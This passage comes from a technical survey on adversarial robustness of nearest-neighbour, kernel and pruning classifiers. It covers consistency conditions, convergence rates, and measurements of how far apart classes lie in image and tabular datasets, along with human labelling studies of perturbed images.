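The correct label below one half is $-1$. Take the training points between $\frac12-\Delta$ and $\frac12-\frac34\Delta$, and divide them into separate groups of $k$ consecutive points. There are about $\Delta n/(4k)$ groups. For each of them there is a location whose $k$ nearest neighbours are exactly the members of that group. Every label is positive with probability at least $\frac12-\Delta$, so the positive labels win the vote in a given group with probability of roughly $e^{-2k\Delta^2}$ or more, ignoring factors that matter less. With $k=C\ln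 n$, the expected number of groups with the wrong majority is about

$$\frac{\Delta n}{4C\ln n}\cdot n^{-2C\Delta^2},$$

which grows without limit if $\Delta<1/\sqrt{2C}$. A larger $C$ only moves the wrong votes closer to the border.

With a million examples, $\ln n$ is about 13.8. Suppose $k=15$ and $\Delta=0.2$. The stretch from 0.3 to 0.35 contains about 50,000 training points, or 3,300 groups of 15. Each group has at least a 5% chance of containing 8 or more positive labels, so at least about 170 groups vote the wrong way. At $\kappa=0.5$, the region of every input between 0.3 and 0.325 contains the whole stretch, so the classifier is not astute at any of these inputs, which are 2.5% of the data. More data will not help if $k$ keeps growing in proportion to $\ln n$.

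With $k=1{,}000$, which is $\sqrt n$, the chance that a given group in this stretch votes the wrong way is below $10^{-19}$, so the 50,000 overlapping groups almost certainly all vote correctly.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule is neighbourhood-consistent if $k_n$ grows faster than $\log n$ and $k_n/n$ tends to zero. For ordinary consistency, $k_n$ can tend to infinity arbitrarily slowly, because a few wrong votes at scattered points hardly affect accuracy.

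### Counting the possible votes

The same counting works for weighted votes. If we number the training points from the heaviest weight to the lightest, write $Y_j=y_1+\dots+y_j$, and set $w_{n+1}=0$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i=\sum_{j=1}^n (w_j-w_{j+1})\,Y_j.$$

A weighted vote is thus a mixture of simple votes among the $j$ heaviest voters. If these simple votes are all correct, the weighted vote is too. The proof has to control every group of voters that can arise at some location, and the *splitting number* $T(W,S)$ counts them. It is the number of different sets of the form

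$$\{\,i:\ d(x,x_i)\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ w_i(x)\ge\beta\,\}$$

as the location $x$ and the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary. A sample of $n$ points has $2^n$ subsets, but for nearest neighbours and kernels with decreasing weights, the relevant sets are essentially the training points inside some ball. In $d$ dimensions, there are at most on the order of $n^{d+3}$ of them.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem uses a sequence $t_n$, the size above which a group is large enough to trust. A weight function is neighbourhood-consistent on a distribution if:

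1. It is consistent on that distribution in the ordinary sense.
2. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, the expected value of $\sup_x\sum_i w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1[d(x,x_i)>r_p(x)]$ tends to zero, where the probability radius $r_p(x)$ is the radius at which a ball around $x$ has probability $p$.
3. The expected value of $t_n\sup_{x,i}w_i(x)$ tends to zero, so groups smaller than $t_n$ have almost no weight.
4. The expected value of $\log T(W,S)/t_n$ tends to zero, so there are few groups compared with how reliable each one is.

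The second and third conditions are Stone's locality and precision with a supremum over all locations. Locality uses the probability radius because a location far from the data has no training points within any small fixed distance. The fourth condition is new. With labels counted as $+1$ or $-1$, if all members of a group of size $t_n$ come from places where $\eta$ exceeds $\frac12+\Delta$, their average label falls below $\Delta$ with probability at most $e^{-t_n\Delta^2/2}$. The chance that this happens in at least one of $T$ groups is at most $T$ times as large, which is still small when $t_n$ is much larger than $\log T$.

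For nearest neighbours, the largest weight is $1/k_n$ and $\log T$ is about $d\log n$, so $t_n$ must be much larger than $\log n$ and much smaller than $k_n$. Such a sequence exists exactly when $k_n$ grows faster than $\log n$, and the paper uses $t_n=\sqrt{d\,k_n\log n}$. The proof also assumes that $\eta$ is continuous, which the published theorem omits.

### Conditions for kernel classifiers

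For kernel classifiers, the 2021 paper requires a decreasing, integrable kernel with $K(cx)/K(x)\to0$ for $c>1$. The bandwidth must satisfy $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$, which are the usual conditions for accuracy, and also

$$\frac{n}{\log n}\,K\!\left(\frac{x}{h_n}\right)\to\infty\quad\text{for every }x\ge0.$$

This last condition is the kernel counterpart of the requirement to grow faster than $\log n$. It makes the combined weight of training points at any fixed distance large enough that no single point dominates the vote. For the exponential kernel $K(x)=e^{-x}$, it holds if $h_n$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\log n$. For the Gaussian kernel $K(x)=e^{-x^2}$, it holds if $h_n$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. These bandwidths are much wider than those usually needed for accuracy, which can shrink like a power of $n$.

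A bandwidth can meet the condition in the limit and still be far from meeting it at any realistic sample size. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's experiments use the exponential kernel with $h_n=1/(10\sqrt{\log n})$. At distance $x=1$, the expression above first exceeds 1 at a sample size of about $10^{47}$. The rule still did well on small samples, which suggests the condition is much stronger than necessary.

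Histograms fail to reach this target too, because some of their empty cells lie in the neighbourhood-preserving region of an input.

### Experiments on synthetic data

In 2020, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared the 1-nearest-neighbour rule with the histogram classifier on the Halfmoon dataset. They measured distance by the largest change in either coordinate and computed the exact nearest adversarial example for each test input. Without noise, Halfmoon's crescents are 0.1-separated. At radius 0.1, the astuteness of the nearest-neighbour rule approached 1 as the sample grew, while the histogram's approached 0.5. The histogram's cells shrink with more data, so eventually almost every positive input is within 0.1 of an empty cell, which has the default label $-1$.

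They then added noise with standard deviation 0.08, pruned at $r=0.1$ and attacked at radius 0.09, a slack of $\gamma=0.01$. Astuteness levelled off at 0.8 for pruned nearest neighbours and 0.7 for the pruned histogram. The nearest-neighbour figure is consistent with the theorem, but the paper does not give the best possible astuteness on the noisy data, so the experiment cannot confirm that 0.8 is optimal.

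In their 2021 experiment, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers on data that need different amounts of robustness in different places. Positive inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 and negative inputs on an off-centre circle of radius 0.2 inside it, so the gap between them varies from 0.3 to 1.3. The positive circle has 70% of the data. Errors flip 20% of the labels, which limits any classifier's accuracy to 0.8. They measured astuteness over $V_x^\kappa$ for $\kappa=0.1$, 0.3 and 0.5, using a grid search on three sets of 20 test points, so an astuteness of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05.

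With the exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8 for every $\kappa$, but more slowly for larger $\kappa$. With the kernel $1/(1+x^2)$ and a bandwidth of $1/(10n^{1/3})$, accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and astuteness was lower for larger $\kappa$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute this to the kernel's heavy tail.

The kernel's heavy tail may not be the cause of the poor results. With a very small bandwidth, the kernel weights each distant training point by the inverse square of its distance. The average of that weight over a circle has a simple formula, which for these two circles places the limiting border on a circle of radius about 0.52 centred at 0.35 on the line through both centres. That border cuts into the regions $V_x^\kappa$ only if $\kappa$ is above about 0.58, so the heavy tail should do no harm in the limit at the values tested. The more likely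 cause is the narrow bandwidth, which is only 0.01 at 1,000 examples and leaves few nearby points to outweigh the flipped labels.

### Pruning on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial pruning in 2020 on nine two-class datasets, including Halfmoon, medical data and pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and reduced the images to 25 dimensions. They pruned at $r=0.3$, then trained 1-nearest-neighbour, 3-nearest-neighbour, decision-tree and random-forest classifiers on the remaining points.

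The *defscore* is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found, divided by the same average for the undefended classifier. By this measure, pruning improved robustness in all 36 combinations of dataset and classifier, with scores from 1.04 to 4.69, but adversarial training made the 1-nearest-neighbour rule less robust on eight of the nine datasets.

The score averages over 100 test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so it does not count inputs that the defended classifier now gets wrong. The appendix gives accuracies on 200 test inputs. The table shows results for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, for which the attack was exact.

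| Dataset | Training examples kept | Defscore | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 1.65 | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 1.41 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Forest cover type | 71% | 4.38 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes | 67% | 4.69 | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0 and 6 | 61% | 2.59 | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 5 | 87% | 1.19 | 100% | 98.0% |
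| Fourclass | 68% | 3.09 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 2.78 | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 86% | 1.39 | 97.5% | 96.5% |

The classifier with the highest score, on the diabetes data, is no more accurate than a constant one. After pruning at $r=0.5$, the 3-nearest-neighbour rule gave every diabetes test input the same label, and its accuracy was also 66%. The average distance tends to be larger for nearly constant classifiers, because their borders are far from most inputs. Decision trees sometimes lost more accuracy, falling from 95% to 67% on Halfmoon.

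Even if we count each misclassified input as having distance zero, pruning increases the average distance of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule on all nine datasets, by factors from 1.16 to 4.45. The choice of radius matters a lot. On Halfmoon, pruning at $r=0.1$ gave a defscore of 2.60 with an accuracy of 91.5%. This was nearly as robust as pruning at $r=0.3$, and it lost almost no accuracy.

The convergence theorem does not strictly cover these experiments. The pruning and attacks used the largest change in any feature as the distance, but the nearest-neighbour classifiers used Euclidean distance. Test inputs in 25 dimensions can also be far from every training point. These two facts may explain why the average distance to an adversarial example on MNIST was only 0.097 after pruning at $r=0.3$.

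### How fast do the rules converge?

The 2020 and 2021 theorems don't give the amount of data a rule needs. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) points out this gap in earlier work on non-parametric methods. It derives the best possible convergence rates for regression, in which a rule predicts a number instead of a label.

The proof for pruned nearest neighbours implies a crude rate. If $s$ balls of radius $\gamma$ cover all the inputs, the proof compares label frequencies in at most $2^s$ unions of balls, and a standard bound makes all the errors at most of order $\sqrt{s/n}$ with $n$ examples. The paper's own lemma requires far more data, with a sample size that grows like $s\,2^{2s}$. With $\gamma=0.1$, a grid of 64 balls covers the unit square, so the $\sqrt{s/n}$ bound is of order 0.08 for 10,000 examples. In ten dimensions a similar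 grid needs about $10^{12}$ balls. Real data that occupy only a few dimensions would need fewer.

For classification, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 result with the optimal rate

$$\max\Big\{\,n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)},\ \ r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}\Big\}.$$

$\beta$ measures how smooth $\eta$ is, and $\alpha$ is larger when fewer inputs have $\eta$ close to one half. The first term shrinks with more data, but the second depends only on the attack size $r$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ in two dimensions, the terms are $n^{-1/2}$ and $r^2$. At $r=0.1$, ignoring constants, the second term is larger beyond about 10,000 examples, so more data helps little. In 25 dimensions the first term is $n^{-2/27}$, and halving it takes over 11,000 times as much data.

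This rate assumes that the perturbations are either random or aimed using the true $\eta$, and do not depend on the learned classifier. It therefore does not cover an attacker who looks for the weak points of a particular nearest-neighbour rule. Zhang and colleagues' own 2026 analysis studies how the shape of the decision boundary affects the best possible rates when the smoothness of $\eta$ can vary with direction. Their benchmark is the ordinary Bayes error, so their rates do not measure progress towards the r-optimal classifier.

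*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) gives a rate in the radius instead of the sample size. If the densities of the two classes cross at a nonzero angle, the regions of the r-optimal classifier differ from those of the Bayes classifier by a distance of at most order $r^{1/(d+2)}$. In two dimensions at $r=0.01$, $r^{1/(d+2)}$ is about 0.32, but according to the paper the true order is probably $r$, which is 0.01. The difference matters to anyone who prunes with a small radius and wants to stay close to the Bayes classifier.

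### Rules, targets and conditions

In the table, "Bayes accuracy only" means that a rule's accuracy converges but its robustness may not.

| Rule | Target reached | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ nearest neighbours, fixed $k$ | None if labels are noisy | |
| $k_n$ nearest neighbours, $k_n$ of order $\log n$ | Bayes accuracy only | |
| $k_n$ nearest neighbours, $k_n$ at least of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ | Robust wherever the Bayes classifier is | $k_n/n\to0$, continuity conditions |
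| $k_n$ nearest neighbours, $k_n$ growing faster than $\log n$ | Neighbourhood-preserving classifier | $k_n/n\to0$, continuous $\eta$ |
| $k_n$ nearest neighbours, including $k_n=1$ | Best astuteness at $r$ | r-separated data, $k_n/n\to0$ |
| Pruning, then $k_n$ nearest neighbours, including $k_n=1$ | Best astuteness at $r$ | $k_n/n\to0$, largest separated subset |
| Kernel classifier | Best astuteness at $r$ | r-separated data, fast-falling kernel, $h_n\to0$ |
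| Pruning, then kernel classifier | Best astuteness at $r$ | Fast-falling kernel, $h_n\to0$, largest separated subset |
| Kernel classifier with slowly shrinking bandwidth | Neighbourhood-preserving classifier | Fast-falling integrable kernel, $h_n\to0$, $nh_n^d\to\infty$, $\frac{n}{\log n}K(x/h_n)\to\infty$, continuous $\eta$ |
| Histogram | Bayes accuracy only | Cell limit $k_n\to\infty$, $k_n/n\to0$ |

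## Do the targets differ on real data?

To bound how much the targets differ at a given radius $r$, we can measure the share of inputs whose class distance is at most $2r$. By the earlier bounds, the r-optimal classifier loses at most this share in accuracy, and the neighbourhood-preserving classifier loses at most this share in astuteness. If the share is 1%, choosing the wrong target lowers accuracy or astuteness by at most one percentage point.

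Researchers can't compute the share exactly because it depends on the unknown distribution. Instead, they have measured distances between labelled examples, calculated the best possible astuteness on samples, and asked people to label perturbed images.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), a separate paper from the one on adversarial pruning, measured how far apart differently labelled images are. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

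The four datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, sorted into nine classes. The table gives the smallest distance in each case. The last column is for images with random labels.

| Dataset | Attack radius $r$ | Between training images | From test to training images | Between training images, random labels |
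|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance exceeds $2r$, so the samples are r-separated at typical attack radii. SVHN is closest to the threshold, with a distance of 0.094 and $2r = 0.062$.

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two are copies of the same image, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third is a 5 labelled 1. In Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues ignored three pairs of duplicates, labelled cat in one copy and dog in the other, and two other noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero. The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, but the bound on lost accuracy depends on a share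 of the images, and three in 73,257 is only 0.004%.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the support is $r$-separated and labels are certain, some classifier has astuteness 1 at radius $r$. The classifier they construct predicts the class whose support is nearest, so with two classes it is the neighbourhood-preserving classifier.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" concludes that robust networks lose accuracy because of training methods, and that the loss is not inherent in the data. To show that networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, the paper reports results for networks trained on the test images themselves. These networks classified at least 99.9% of the test images correctly under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

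### What a sample can and cannot show

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns the support, while the measurements are of samples. They argue that even if the supports are close, close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible.

Their own experiment with random labels shows that separation in a sample is weak evidence about the distribution. With random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images is 0.125, twice the 0.062 needed at the standard radius, so this sample is r-separated too. Yet no classifier can predict random labels for new images with more than 10% accuracy. A flexible enough classifier could fit all 50,000 randomly labelled training images and be robust at each of them, so fitting the test images robustly doesn't show that the distribution allows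 robustness either.

The typical distances explain why. With the original labels, the average CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from the nearest image of another class, and with random labels it is 0.476 away. The sample is so sparse that an image has hardly any neighbours of any class within reach of an attack.

This can happen in far fewer dimensions than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose that inputs are uniformly distributed in a 25-dimensional cube with side 1 and a coin flip decides each label. Among 50,000 examples, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels is typically about 0.25, which is larger than in CIFAR-10. No classifier is right more than half of the time on this distribution, even though the sample alone would seem to allow perfect robustness.

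None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062 of a training image from another class. If the test images are random draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 new images would be that close to one of these training images from another class. But the distance between classes depends on every photograph that could occur, and the training set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

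The measurement can also miss wrong labels, because a mislabelled image reduces the smallest distance only if the sample contains a similar image with the right label. If 1% of labels were wrong at random, the smallest distance might not change, even though no classifier could exceed an astuteness of about 99%.

*OCCAM* (2024) repeated the measurement on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, using features that trained networks extract from the images. Different classes were again typically some distance apart, but distances between features do not measure how much an attacker would have to change the pixels.

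### Estimating the best possible astuteness

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest error under attack that any classifier can have on a sample, rather than looking only at the closest pair. As in the earlier graph problem, the largest matching of conflicting pairs gives this error. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes (cats and horses in CIFAR-10).

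When the attacker could change every pixel value by up to $r$, the unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 was zero up to about $r=0.2$, more than six times the standard radius. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this error was almost always zero below $r=0.5$, the radius at which an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Yang and colleagues cite these results as further evidence against an inevitable trade-off, but at the standard radius the results add nothing beyond the measured distances. If differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are all at least 0.212 apart, no two of them conflict at any radius below 0.106, so the calculation must return zero.

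Estimates of this kind are also optimistic, because they use the best classifier for the particular sample. A fixed classifier has the same astuteness on a random sample, on average, as on the distribution, so the best astuteness on the sample is on average at least as high as the best on the distribution. An unavoidable error clearly above zero is therefore evidence that the classes overlap, but an error of zero on a few thousand images is only weak evidence that they don't.

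Using Euclidean distance, Bhagoji and colleagues found that some error was unavoidable at larger radii. Adversarially trained networks had more error than this minimum, and the gap grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Because both errors are for the same images, a lack of data cannot explain this part of the networks' shortfall. Training no longer converged beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST.

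With more than two classes, matching pairs of images is not enough. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also includes larger groups of images that an attacker can move to the same point. It reports that ignoring the largest groups has little effect on the result and makes the calculation feasible on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach from counting errors to training losses such as cross-entropy.

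### Perturbed images that people label differently

Even if no two real images are close together, a perturbed image may look like it belongs to another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then altered the test digit to look more like it, within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

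At a radius of 0.3, 21% of the program's alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%.

Differently labelled MNIST training images are at least 0.737 apart, so the sample is r-separated at $r=0.3$. On this sample, the r-optimal and neighbourhood-preserving classifiers would both keep the original label for every perturbation up to that size, but people would disagree with them about altered versions of at least a fifth of the digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain these altered images, because its digits are centred and straightened. If so, the distribution can be r-separated even though human labels change within the radius.

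A certified network was mathematically guaranteed to give at least 87% of test digits their original label under every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at that radius, the network matched the original label 96% of the time but people's labels 63% of the time. On the manually altered digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The network therefore has high astuteness but low robustness under the error-region definition, which requires a prediction to match the perturbed image's own label.

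Robust training made such mistakes more common. Among the digits whose label people changed at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none.

In the earlier user study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, changes of 25/255 per colour value fooled people on CIFAR-10. Half the smallest distance between classes in the training set is about 27/255, so people can be misled at a radius where the training set is still r-separated.

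In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the much smaller standard radius of 8/255. Their best network correctly classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

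An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network, because the image now seemed to show another class. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

On average, the raters labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that the raters would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly. The attack targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure human robustness, and an attack on human vision itself could lower accuracy further. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of the errors come from small, unclear photographs.

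An invalid image also doesn't show that the r-optimal classifier must fail there. If an altered cat looks like a dog but no genuine dog photograph lies nearby, a classifier can call it a cat without losing astuteness on genuine dogs. The study measures how often a constant label within 8/255 conflicts with human judgement, not how often a photograph has a class distance below 16/255.

### How much of the gap belongs to the target?

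*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 78.80% accuracy and 62.12% under attack for a Swin-L network with the MeanSparse method. The table splits the errors under attack into those that also occur without one and those the attack adds.

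| Benchmark | Radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Errors without attack | Errors added by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 6.3 points | 20.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21.2 points | 16.7 points |

On CIFAR-10, the best possible astuteness at 8/255 could be anywhere between about 74% and 100%. A trained network achieves the lower figure, provided that AutoAttack misses few successful perturbations, and the samples give no upper limit below 100%.

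The human study lets us roughly divide the 26.3 points of error on CIFAR-10. About 7 points are images whose original label the raters could not recover, or 9.5 points if we use the average person's accuracy. The remaining 17 to 19 points are images that people still recognise, so learning is probably responsible for about two thirds to three quarters of the error. The rest is better described as a fault in the robustness requirement than as a proven limit on astuteness. This division relies on three raters from the team that built the network.

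Progress at the same radius is stronger evidence that learning matters, because the best possible astuteness on CIFAR-10 has not changed. The most robust network that Yang and colleagues trained in 2020 reached 52.3% under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The 2024 network is more than 21 points better, so at least that much of the 2020 error was avoidable.

The 2020 networks also generalised badly. One trained with TRADES correctly classified 91% of its training images under attack but only 49% of test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this gap from 43 to 26 points and raised test accuracy under attack to 52.3%.

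More computation may not remove the remaining error. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results, which level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching the estimated human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, but their best network took a little over $10^{21}$. They attribute both the plateau and the similar human figure to invalid images. But the curves describe one family of networks and one training method, so the plateau could also be a limit of that method.

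Classes can also be far apart and still hard to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image in a separated dataset may be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class, so the 1-nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that class separation is a poor guide to the best training radius. Overall accuracy was highest at about twice the radius that the separation suggested on two-dimensional data, and at less than a fifth of the suggested radius on CIFAR-10.

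Robust training also lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* reports 99.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its reference network without robust training, nearly 6 points above the leading robust network. It still finds a substantial loss between networks with the same architecture. The r-optimal classifier could lose that much only if at least 6% of photographs had a class distance of 16/255 or less. The training set contains no two photographs from different classes that close, though as the random labels show, a sample this sparse could miss such pairs.

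For ImageNet, the evidence does not support a similar division. More than half of the errors under attack also occur without any attack. Yang and colleagues measured distances on Restricted ImageNet, which merges many similar classes into nine. Tramèr and colleagues cite a cat that looks like a shower curtain print after a change of 16/255, but this is four times the standard radius. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached that conclusion after examining 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, so accuracy under attack is not a substitute for a human study.

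### Low-dimensional data

Tables of measurements, such as medical or financial records, often have far fewer dimensions than images, so a sample can reveal overlap more easily. Among 1,000 points spread evenly over a square with side 1, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.013 away, compared with about 0.5 in a 25-dimensional cube with side 1.

In the earlier pruning experiments, the share of training examples that pruning keeps is the best astuteness any classifier can have on that sample. At $r=0.3$, pruning kept over 90% of the examples in the Australian credit and breast cancer data, but only about 70% in the diabetes and forest cover type data, so the choice of target can matter a great deal on those two datasets.

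However, a radius of 0.3 is nearly a third of each feature's range, so these shares are weak evidence about smaller changes. At a very small radius, pruning removes only identical inputs with different labels, even if the labels are noisy. The share removed also depends on the choice of features. Pruning at 0.3 would remove nothing from the full MNIST images, but it removed 14% of the digits 1 and 7 after Yang and colleagues had reduced them to 25 rescaled dimensions.

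Tabular data also has no standard radius like 8/255. A credit applicant may be able to change their reported income but not their age, so a shift of 0.1 can be trivial in one column and impossible in another. Whether the targets differ on such data depends on which changes an attacker can make.
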